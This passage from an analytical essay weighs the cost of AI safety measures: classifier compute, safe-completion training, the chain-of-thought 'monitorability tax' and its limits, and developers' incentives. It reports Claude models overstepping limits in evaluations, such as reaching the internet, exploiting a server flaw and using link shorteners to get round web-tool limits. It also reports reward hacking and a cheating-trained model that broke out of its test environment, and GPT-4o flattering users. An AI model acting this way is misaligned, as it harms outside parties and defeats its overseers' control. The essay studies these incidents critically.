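In an intermediate version, the screen was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second classifier and passed on about 10 percent of exchanges to it. If c₂ is the second classifier's compute per exchange, the average was about 0.33c₂ + 0.10c₂ = 0.43c₂. The screen accounted for 77 percent of that, so any further saving had to come mainly from the screen. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its response. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5 percent of exchanges, so the average drops to roughly 0.055c₂, about an eighth of the intermediate version's.

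A screen that uses little compute doesn't need to be very accurate, because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. When it wrongly flags something, a classifier that uses more compute checks it, and the user normally notices nothing. If the screen could refuse on its own, the company would have to make it either more accurate, which would take more compute, or less sensitive.

Screening accounted for only part of the saving. A newer, more efficient version of the compute-intensive classifier cut compute to about a third by itself. The table gives results for every design in the series.

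| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, as rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and response read together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model as screen | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe as screen | 3.5 | 0.050% |

These figures also give an estimate of the final overhead. If the 2025 design added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model, the design with 50 percent more overhead added 35.6 percent (23.7 × 1.5). The final version adds about one-fortieth of that, or 0.9 percent (35.6 ÷ 40). Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an overhead of roughly 1 percent.

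The estimate holds only if the baselines match, and they may not. Cunningham and colleagues compared their system with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, not with the version that produced the 23.7 percent figure. The company's figure also assumes the safeguard protects Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifiers would add a higher percentage to the cost of running a smaller model.

The baseline matters even more for refusals. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073 percent of traffic, the drop is only about a third. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, so the last round of savings led to a few extra refusals. The 0.05 percent figure comes from a trial in which the classifiers assessed a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking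 anyone.

The evidence that the new system is safer is weaker than the evidence that it uses less computation. Paid testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the rebuilt 2025 design. At the older design's rate, they would have found three or four on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. Even so, a system that is at least about as safe and uses a small fraction of the computation shifts the trade-off curve outward. Whether more efficient methods lead to more safety overall depends on what competing developers do with the savings.

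The 1 percent covers only computing. Anthropic also paid for the research and for more than 1,700 hours of testing. These costs are mostly one-off, so a large company can bear them more easily than a small one because it has more traffic to spread them over.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Anthropic's classifiers still either block an exchange or let it through. OpenAI similarly used to train its models to either comply fully with a request or refuse it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the difficulty with a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from a hobbyist or from somebody building a bomb. In tests, the company's o3 model gave full technical details when such a request was worded neutrally, but refused to give the same details when the wording sounded more suspicious.

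For GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to consider how much harm its answer could do, and to be as helpful as it can within that limit. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how the reward works during reinforcement learning. One grader scores a response for helpfulness, h, and another scores it for safety, s, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

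$$r = h \cdot s$$

In an invented example, a detailed and dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness (h) and 0 for safety (s), a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and general advice with a warning scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general advice. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would have earned 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, nearly the same reward. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. A borderline answer gets a safety score between 0 and 1, so the penalty grows with the seriousness of the violation.

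Goldratt's method of resolving a conflict by questioning its assumptions applies here. The old conflict between refusing too much and helping criminals rested partly on the assumption that a model must either comply or refuse.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change in a controlled experiment on two models that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared two deployed models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects as well. They used about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects, and an AI model graded the responses. In the controlled experiment, the new training made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. Helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and unclear requests, and by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, safety improved by 9 percentage points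 on unclear requests and by 10 on malicious ones.

However, the helpfulness scale favours the new method. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark, while a refusal with safety advice, which the training taught the model to write, gets a higher one. OpenAI had also relaxed its policy to let models give general information on some subjects where they used to refuse. Part of the difference between o3 and GPT-5 may therefore come from the policy change rather than a better method.

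Human reviewers, who judged responses to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy, provide a partial check. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90 percent of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 87 percent of the old model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53 percent of cases and the old one in 30 percent; the rest were ties.

The failures that remained were also milder. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's. In one category of the controlled experiment, malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, the new model was unsafe slightly more often than the old one, but Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were mostly less severe.

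Part of the trade-off remains. GPT-5 answered the neutrally worded fireworks request with safety standards, advice to consult the manufacturer and an offer to draft a checklist, but left out the numbers. This is better than a bare refusal and safer than o3's full answer. A licensed technician who needed the numbers would still not get them, because the model could not determine who was asking. A better reward formula cannot provide that information.

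### The price of readable reasoning

Another trade-off could grow as models become more efficient. Because a reasoning model writes out its thoughts before acting, another model can read them and look for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict such properties of a model's behaviour. They score it by multiplying the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

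Guan and colleagues tested several deployed models, including GPT-5 Thinking and o3. Monitors with access to the models' reasoning did far better than monitors given only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Safety therefore conflicts directly with efficiency, because every additional word of reasoning takes computing power to produce. The monitor also uses computing power, and in most of these tests it was GPT-5 Thinking itself, set to reason at length.

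Model size also affects this trade-off. A larger model does more computing for each word it writes, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares a family of research models whose initial training compute differed by up to a hundredfold. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

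In an invented example, the large model uses 10 units of computing per word and needs 100 words, while the small one uses 2 units per word and needs 1,000 words. The small model then uses 2,000 units in total instead of 1,000, and the monitor has ten times as much text to read. OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax", and uses the same term for the small loss of capability that can come with the switch. It expects that developers may have to accept this tax when they use more capable models for higher-stakes work.

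The measurements have clear limits. OpenAI trained each research model only once, and one was a noticeable outlier. It measured capability only in mathematics, science and programming, and did not count the time users spend waiting, which also grows with the length of the reasoning. However, the company found no sign in two large training runs that reinforcement learning was making reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI has since released test data and code for other developers, and has added results to the published documentation of its models up to GPT-5.4.

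The tax is hard to remove because the obvious way to save money is to cut the words that the monitor reads. Some researchers are already replacing written reasoning with a small number of internal states, which take less compute to produce but which nobody can read directly. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, used mathematics and question-answering tasks to test whether monitors could still detect when such models had relied on a hint. The type of reasoning mattered less than the task and how much access the monitor had to the model's internal workings. A developer with full access might therefore be able to cut the written reasoning and still monitor the model, at least for simple behaviour of this kind, but an outside evaluator who can see only the model's text could not.

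There are other ways to reduce the tax. OpenAI found that monitoring was more effective when it asked a model follow-up questions about what it had just done and read the reasoning behind its replies. A developer can reserve this for suspicious cases, much as Anthropic reserves its compute-intensive classifier for flagged conversations. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models explicitly for monitorability. If that works without lengthening the reasoning or weakening the model, part of the tax could disappear.

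Giving up efficiency to keep a model's reasoning readable does not guarantee that a monitor will detect what it is meant to detect. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied three reasoning models whose chains of thought anyone can read. In a test on security vulnerabilities, the monitor did no better than always giving the most common verdict, even though it had the reference answer.

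## When does safety work make AI development or adoption faster?

Much of the safety work described so far required a developer to give up some capability, money or time. Other safety work may bring benefits that make up for those losses, for any of four reasons. Customers may adopt reliable systems sooner, and preventing a fault may cost less than repairing it. Avoiding accidents may spare the industry a public backlash. Finally, a model that does what people intend may be a better product.

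### Adoption where mistakes are costly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that concern about accidents already limits how fast organisations adopt AI. They had earlier listed about 50 kinds of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for example by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think a major reason is that testers can't anticipate all the conditions a more complex model will face in use. If they are right, better evidence of reliability would speed up adoption.

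Their main example is a tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, a prescription is a good sign of sepsis because it often means a doctor already suspected it. A tool that relies on this clue scores well on old records but can't warn a doctor who hasn't noticed anything yet.

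However, hospitals had adopted the tool because it appeared reliable, and were already using it when its weakness became known. A developer therefore gains from making a system look reliable, but making it truly reliable brings a further gain only if buyers can tell the difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving car companies and find that the safer ones did better in business. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and it was still unclear how much these would hurt the company. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference in success. Four companies are a small sample, though, and better engineering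 could have made Waymo both safer and more successful. Cruise's case also depended on a regulator with the power to revoke its licence.

In social media, by contrast, a company whose recommendation algorithm harms people may lose little business, because researchers still dispute how much harm these algorithms do.

The main limit on adoption may also be something other than safety. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work around production lines, and safer motors would not have removed that need.

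Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, extend the adoption argument to emerging economies. They call the choice between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy", partly because people will use AI only if they trust it, and trust depends on safeguards that suit local conditions. They also expect trained staff, laws and safety agencies to help a country build an AI industry.

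This is plausible, but the published version is a two-page abstract that mentions case studies without presenting them. It also cites a 2025 Reuters report headlined "Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust". If trust is already high in these countries, low trust is probably not what limits adoption. Governments short of money would still have to fund a safety agency by cutting spending on something else.

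### Preventing a fault or repairing it

Suppose a check costs c and has a probability p of finding a serious fault, which would cost the developer R to repair after release. The check saves the developer money on average if

$$c < pR$$

If the fault would also do harm H to other people, the check is worthwhile for society as a whole if

$$c < p(R + H)$$

In an invented example, a check costs $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that would cost the developer $5 million and everyone else $50 million. The check saves the developer $0.5 million on average, which is less than the check costs, so the developer has no financial reason to run it, even though it saves society as a whole, including the developer, an average of $5.5 million.

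OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, fits this pattern. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and made the model flatter people, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But trials with a small number of users went well and the company had no pre-release test for flattery, so it released the update. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

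A test for flattery might have prevented this. OpenAI decided to add one to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. The company knew what to test for, because its Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly went against it.

But the repair was also cheap for OpenAI, because the old version was ready to use. The greater harm may have been to users who acted on bad advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The case is therefore better evidence that prevention benefits users than that it saves the developer money.

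In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during four cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the test environments and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, though Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Checking the connection before each test would have taken little effort.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three of the incidents. The company then discovered that this scan had missed some transcripts, found the fourth incident among them, and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed.

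Prevention takes more work than it seems to in hindsight, because a developer doesn't know beforehand which check will matter and has to run many that find nothing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April, months before the company discovered the incidents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. The company says this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that the company was slowing some work but not stopping.

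Training involves a similar mix of lost work and delays. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning for a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. By spring, the company was producing training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could check them. It then froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use.

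A month's freeze is a long delay compared with three lost days, so the better argument for it is the harm it may have prevented. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and was willing to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. None of the company's public models tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. But the experiment concentrated the faulty tasks, so it can't show how much damage a small share of them would do in ordinary training.

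A further suspension followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind a paywall or access token, and using link shorteners to get round limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the practical impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

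The suspension protects outside websites, but it also removes a source of safety information. Customers let Claude act on live websites, and tests on imitation sites may not show how it behaves there. Better safeguards around the earlier tests might have let the company protect outside websites without losing that information.

### Releasing often and failing less

Software companies provide the largest body of evidence on whether speed and reliability go together. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google, surveys software professionals every year. It measures speed mainly by how often a team releases changes and how long a finished change takes to reach users. It measures stability mainly by the share of releases that cause a failure and how long the team takes to recover. Over many years, DORA found that teams that did well on speed also tended to do well on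 stability.

The usual explanation is that fast teams release small changes. If a release containing one change fails, the team knows where to look and can quickly undo the change, whereas a failure in a release containing 50 changes could come from any one of them or any combination. Automated tests also catch faults and save the time that people would spend checking by hand.

The surveys can't prove that releasing often makes software more reliable. Respondents choose to take part and report their own team's performance, and skilled engineers or a generous budget could improve both speed and stability. Faster groups also don't always have lower failure rates. In DORA's 2024 report, the fastest group had the lowest failure rate, at 5 percent of changes, but the second-fastest group's rate was 20 percent and the third-fastest group's was 10 percent.

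AI-assisted coding has weakened the link further. DORA's 2024 report estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in delivery speed and a 7.2 percent fall in stability. In the 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 respondents, AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but still with more instability. DORA described AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. One plausible reason for the instability is that AI lets programmers write code faster than their colleagues can test and review it. Anthropic had the same problem with its training environments.

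DORA's findings also concern failures that a team can usually undo, such as an outage. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within a day, but no developer can undo data theft or recall a model that people have downloaded. Frequent small releases are a poor way to learn about irreversible harms.

### Accidents and public backlash

Some supporters of AI also favour safety work for political reasons. In The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), the columnist John Thornhill warns that, without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke public fury and excessive regulation. The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* also argues, from a strongly pro-technology position, that worried people will support a plan that stops development if the industry doesn't offer them one that lets it continue. The essay contrasts nuclear power, where it says excessive concern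 for safety held back progress for decades, with self-driving cars, which regulators let companies introduce step by step.

Public opinion in 2026 gives this some support. Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* and found that 55 to 77 percent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The comparison came after AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems. But the polls asked different questions, and without comparable earlier polls they can't show that the incidents changed anyone's mind. The Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown.

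On 12 June, with no disaster preceding it, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the most severe government intervention that year. Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* that the company had no way to apply such a rule, so it disabled both models for everyone. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the restrictions lasted about three weeks and that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

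The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. This suggests that adding them earlier could have saved the company weeks of lost business. But Anthropic told DW that its tests had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the dispute partly to the company's poor relations with the administration, so developers can't count on safety work to prevent such orders.

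If one careless developer causes a disaster, new rules will probably apply to its careful rivals too. A company that spends more on safety therefore protects the whole industry but pays for it alone, which weakens its incentive to spend. The argument also counts only the possible loss to developers from stricter rules. If the accident revealed a real danger, the public may be better off with slower development.

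### Models that do what people intend

Training a model to follow instructions is the clearest case of safety work that improved the product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers fine-tuned a model on example answers, then used reinforcement learning with a grader trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

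Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model needs far less computing power for each answer. InstructGPT's training on human feedback reduced accuracy on some standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of that loss by mixing in some of the original training. Narayanan and Kapoor write that such training has been "instrumental" in bringing language models to market.

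The benefit has limits, because what users like can differ from what is good for them. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Trial users liked the result, so the update did well on the usual measure of a better product even though it made the model less safe.

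Following a user's intent also offers little protection against misuse. As with the fireworks question, the request often doesn't show who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which could serve a marketer or a fraudster.

Some researchers speak of a "negative alignment tax" when safety training makes a model more capable. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, AI researcher David Krueger criticises the idea because it leaves out the time it takes to establish that a system is safe. People may need weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI system could take the next step in milliseconds. Better training doesn't shorten that discussion, and the faster the system works, the more progress a developer forgoes by waiting for them.

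### Safe enough to sell, but not safe enough

Krueger also objects to all four arguments, using what he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a system that rarely does what people want. As the system improves, it enters the ditch, where it is useful enough to be very profitable but still not trustworthy. Safety work that takes a system only this far speeds up the deployment of a dangerous system.

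Krueger's example is a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. The developer would keep the whole profit, while almost all the risk would fall on other people. If many developers took such bets, disaster would become likely.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that safety measures may make things worse. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk will help her grip the rock for longer, so she will fall from higher up and injure herself more badly. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

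1. A major safety failure will happen, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at the first such failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. With safety measures, the first failure is expected to come when AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Together, these premises imply that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise to reject.

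A simple invented model shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose AI becomes more powerful in steps, and each step has a probability q of causing a major failure. A failure at step k does k units of damage. Development ends after the first failure, or after step n if there has been none. The expected damage is

$$E = \frac{1 - (1-q)^n(1 + nq)}{q}$$

| Last step | Risk of 20% per step | Risk of 10% per step | Risk of 1% per step |
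|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| None | 5 | 10 | 100 |

If AI keeps growing more powerful forever, failure is certain and the argument holds. Cutting the risk per step from 20 to 10 percent then doubles the expected damage. If development ends after 10 steps, the same cut reduces the expected damage. If it ends after 20 steps, cutting the risk to 10 percent increases the expected damage, but cutting it to 1 percent greatly reduces it. Partial cuts in risk are therefore most dangerous when nobody intends to stop development, which is close to Krueger's point.

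The last step could be where developers stop, or where they learn to make all further steps safe. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can make all further steps safe, because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires precise control, which destruction doesn't. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, chance fluctuations would sometimes put danger ahead. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will become perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain.

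The second premise has exceptions too. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could also grab them to slow her fall. Reliable backups and an emergency shutdown might work like this for AI. Cappelen and colleagues also note that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall could be fatal.

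Some evidence supports the third premise. Fable 5 was the first model of its power that Anthropic released to the public, and Tom's Guide attributed the release to new safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI which seems safe attracts funding, which speeds up development. Risk compensation could add to the effect. But some safety measures slow or limit the growth of AI's power. Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments is one example, and a legal limit on how powerful models may become would be another.

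The argument also neglects what people learn from smaller accidents. The intrusions of 2026 fell far short of 10,000 deaths, but they led Anthropic to add real-time monitoring and stronger barriers around its tests. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to each new climb and that people may learn too slowly. That warning is fair, but it doesn't show that safety work is harmful. The argument shows only that a measure that makes AI somewhat more reliable and much easier to sell can increase the total risk if nothing limits what developers build next.

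### Which harms the developer pays for

Self-interest favours safety only to the extent that the developer bears the cost of the harm (R in the earlier formula). Developers bear most of the cost of their own wasted work, such as discarded training or a withdrawn release. They also lose money when a product fails in ways that customers notice and can trace to it. A company will soon lose customers if its coding tool keeps deleting their files.

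Developers lose less from harm that is hard to trace. A user who makes a bad decision after weeks of flattery may never blame the model, and may even rate it highly. Developers may also lose little when the victims are not their customers, such as someone who loses money to a fraudster's AI-written email or an organisation whose website an AI agent has broken into. Unless a court or regulator steps in, the victims bear these losses.

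Governments can stop companies from competing by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor point to meatpacking, mining and steamboats, where companies did this as long as workers and customers bore the consequences. In their account, this competition ends once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause.

Making companies pay for the damage they cause works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a twentieth of it.

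## Is the trade-off sometimes a cover for other problems?

A developer that skips a safety step can say it had no time. Sometimes this is true: a company that will run out of money in 10 days can't wait for the result of a 20-day test. But the same explanation can hide a choice, a disagreement or bad organisation. The company may have had 20 days and preferred to spend them on a new feature. Its managers may have thought the test was worthless and found it easier to blame a deadline than to argue with their own safety staff. Or perhaps nobody reserved the computers, so the test started two weeks late.

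These problems look the same from outside, because in every case the company releases an untested model, but they have different solutions. A faster test would help the company that is short of money, but it wouldn't persuade managers who think testing is pointless.

### Buying safety or buying approval

Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they can't be trusted, often describes developers as trading safety against usefulness. A developer's safety budget is the amount of usefulness or speed it will give up for safety. On this view, people who want more safety can either invent measures that require giving up less or persuade the developer to enlarge its budget. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this model is accurate.

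It is accurate for what the essay calls a "rushed reasonable developer". This developer takes the risks as seriously as its critics do, but something forces it to keep going. For example, it may have a less careful rival a year behind and believe that letting the rival catch up would be a disaster. If measure i reduces risk by sᵢ and costs cᵢ, and the safety budget is B, the developer chooses the set of measures M that solves

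$$\max_M \sum_{i \in M} s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in M} c_i \le B$$

Such a developer will adopt a cheaper safety measure as soon as one becomes available. It may even spend more on safety as its models improve, because extra capability is worth less to a company that already has plenty of it. Redwood Research thinks this effect is weaker in practice, since advances soon spread to other companies.

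The other kind of developer has limited will. It gives the risks less weight than its critics do and acts mainly under pressure. The formula can still work if the people applying the pressure understand the risks and can choose the measures. For instance, valued employees who threaten to resign can name the changes that would reduce risk most for a given cost and see whether the company makes them.

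It fails when the pressure comes from people who have other priorities or can't judge what works. The developer then chooses measures for the approval they bring, so approval takes the place of sᵢ in the sum. An invented example shows the difference. Both developers will accept ten days of delay, and the measures are available at these prices:

| Measure | Days of delay | Harm prevented | Approval gained |
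|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models in training | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Tests by outside experts | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| A long public safety report | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| A filter for offensive language | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The reasonable developer spends ten days on monitoring and outside tests, which prevent 18 units of harm. The developer seeking approval also spends ten days, but picks everything except monitoring and prevents only 10 units.

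If a researcher finds a way to set up the monitoring in one day instead of five, the reasonable developer adopts it and has four days left for other measures. The developer seeking approval still leaves monitoring out, because the other three measures use up the ten days and please its critics more. Better technology has not improved this developer's safety, but critics who understood monitoring and insisted on it would have.

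A legal limit on risk might seem to solve this, since companies would look for the cheapest way to stay below it. Redwood Research doubts that governments will manage it. Its essay predicts that companies will impose a 10 or 20 percent annual risk of AI takeover, and that a government that believed those numbers would take far more drastic action than setting a limit. Companies would therefore meet the limit only with inaccurate risk assessments. This is a forecast, and the essay offers no data on how often developers behave either way. Real companies probably have both kinds of manager.

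### Three questions to ask

Outsiders rarely know a developer's motives, but they can often find out something about the step it skipped.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safety step delay the release at all? | Time may be the real limit | Something else stopped it, such as secrecy or lack of interest |
| Would more staff or money remove the delay? | The developer chose not to pay, or planned badly | The limit is time itself, or knowledge |
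| Would the developer take the step if its rivals had to? | Competition is holding it back | The developer doesn't think the step is worth the cost |

The five-day trial in the earlier invented example is a real limit on speed, because extra evaluators can't shorten it.

Hiring and training skilled evaluators takes time, so more money may not help with this month's release but may be decisive for next year's. A developer that uses a staff shortage as its excuse for several releases in a row has had time to hire more evaluators.

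The question about rivals is the hardest to answer, because it concerns a situation that may never have existed. Two clues are how the developer behaves once its rivals have taken the step voluntarily and whether it supports a rule that would bind everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company that says this would presumably accept the delay if others had to as well. But a company risks little by supporting a rule that legislators aren't about to pass, so its private lobbying is better evidence.

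### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The best-known complaint about lost testing time comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report that testers now had days instead of months. Many outlets repeated it, but they all relied on the same eight sources, so the repetition adds no evidence.

Some details help to distinguish a shortage of time from a choice to test less. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, reports that the company had reduced the resources for testing as well as the time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

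OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The company was denying that it had given up any worthwhile safety, rather than saying it lacked time.

Months of testing can delay a release, so time could have been a real limit, but the reported cut in resources suggests otherwise. A developer that had lost months to competition and still wanted the same level of safety would have added testers, as the invented developer did by doubling its evaluators. However, the summaries don't show whether OpenAI had fewer testers in total or had spread the same number over more models. Spreading them over more models would be a planning problem, which a company growing as fast as OpenAI could have fixed within a year.

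City AM attributes the hurry to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, and notes that neither Britain nor the United States had binding rules on such testing. Competition may well have mattered, but OpenAI also had an older internal disagreement. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that Jan Leike, the former head of alignment, had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over safety strategy before leaving in 2024. If leaders and safety staff disagree about how much testing a model needs, a longer schedule won't resolve the disagreement, because the leaders will see the extra weeks as wasted.

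The evidence therefore fits a mixture of competition and choice. Separating the two would require knowing the company's testing budget for each model before and after the change.

### Safety work that stays unpublished

Two public statements in July 2025 led some commentators to see a general conflict between speed and safety in the industry. One was by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI, and the other was by Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI. Both were about publication, which takes much less time than testing.

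French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* describes the company growing from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year. A team of about 17 built its coding agent, Codex, in seven weeks, and French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight most nights. French-Owen also rejects the idea that OpenAI neglected safety. Many people worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and less on the risk of AI seeking power. But OpenAI never published most of this work, and French-Owen thought it "really should do more to get it out there".

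TAO Daily's *Can speed and safety truly coexist in the AI race?* calls this a "Safety-Velocity Paradox" and suggests that publishing safety research feels like a distraction when a company is in such a hurry. French-Owen doesn't give that reason or any other. A company can publish safety research after a release, so writing it up need not delay the release. Money was hardly the obstacle either, since French-Owen writes that nearly every expense was negligible compared with the cost of processors. Staff could also change teams quickly when managers wanted them to. When the Codex team asked for experienced engineers to help meet its launch date, two joined the next day.

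The essay contains other possible explanations for why safety work went unpublished. OpenAI was so secretive that French-Owen couldn't tell outsiders in detail what he was working on. Researchers chose many of their own projects and tended to avoid problems that seemed boring or solved. The company also duplicated work, with at least half a dozen pieces of software for jobs such as managing queues. Secrecy and a preference for new problems would keep safety work unpublished even in a company with no deadlines. But this is one engineer's view from the product side, and some of the safety staff may have been too busy to write.

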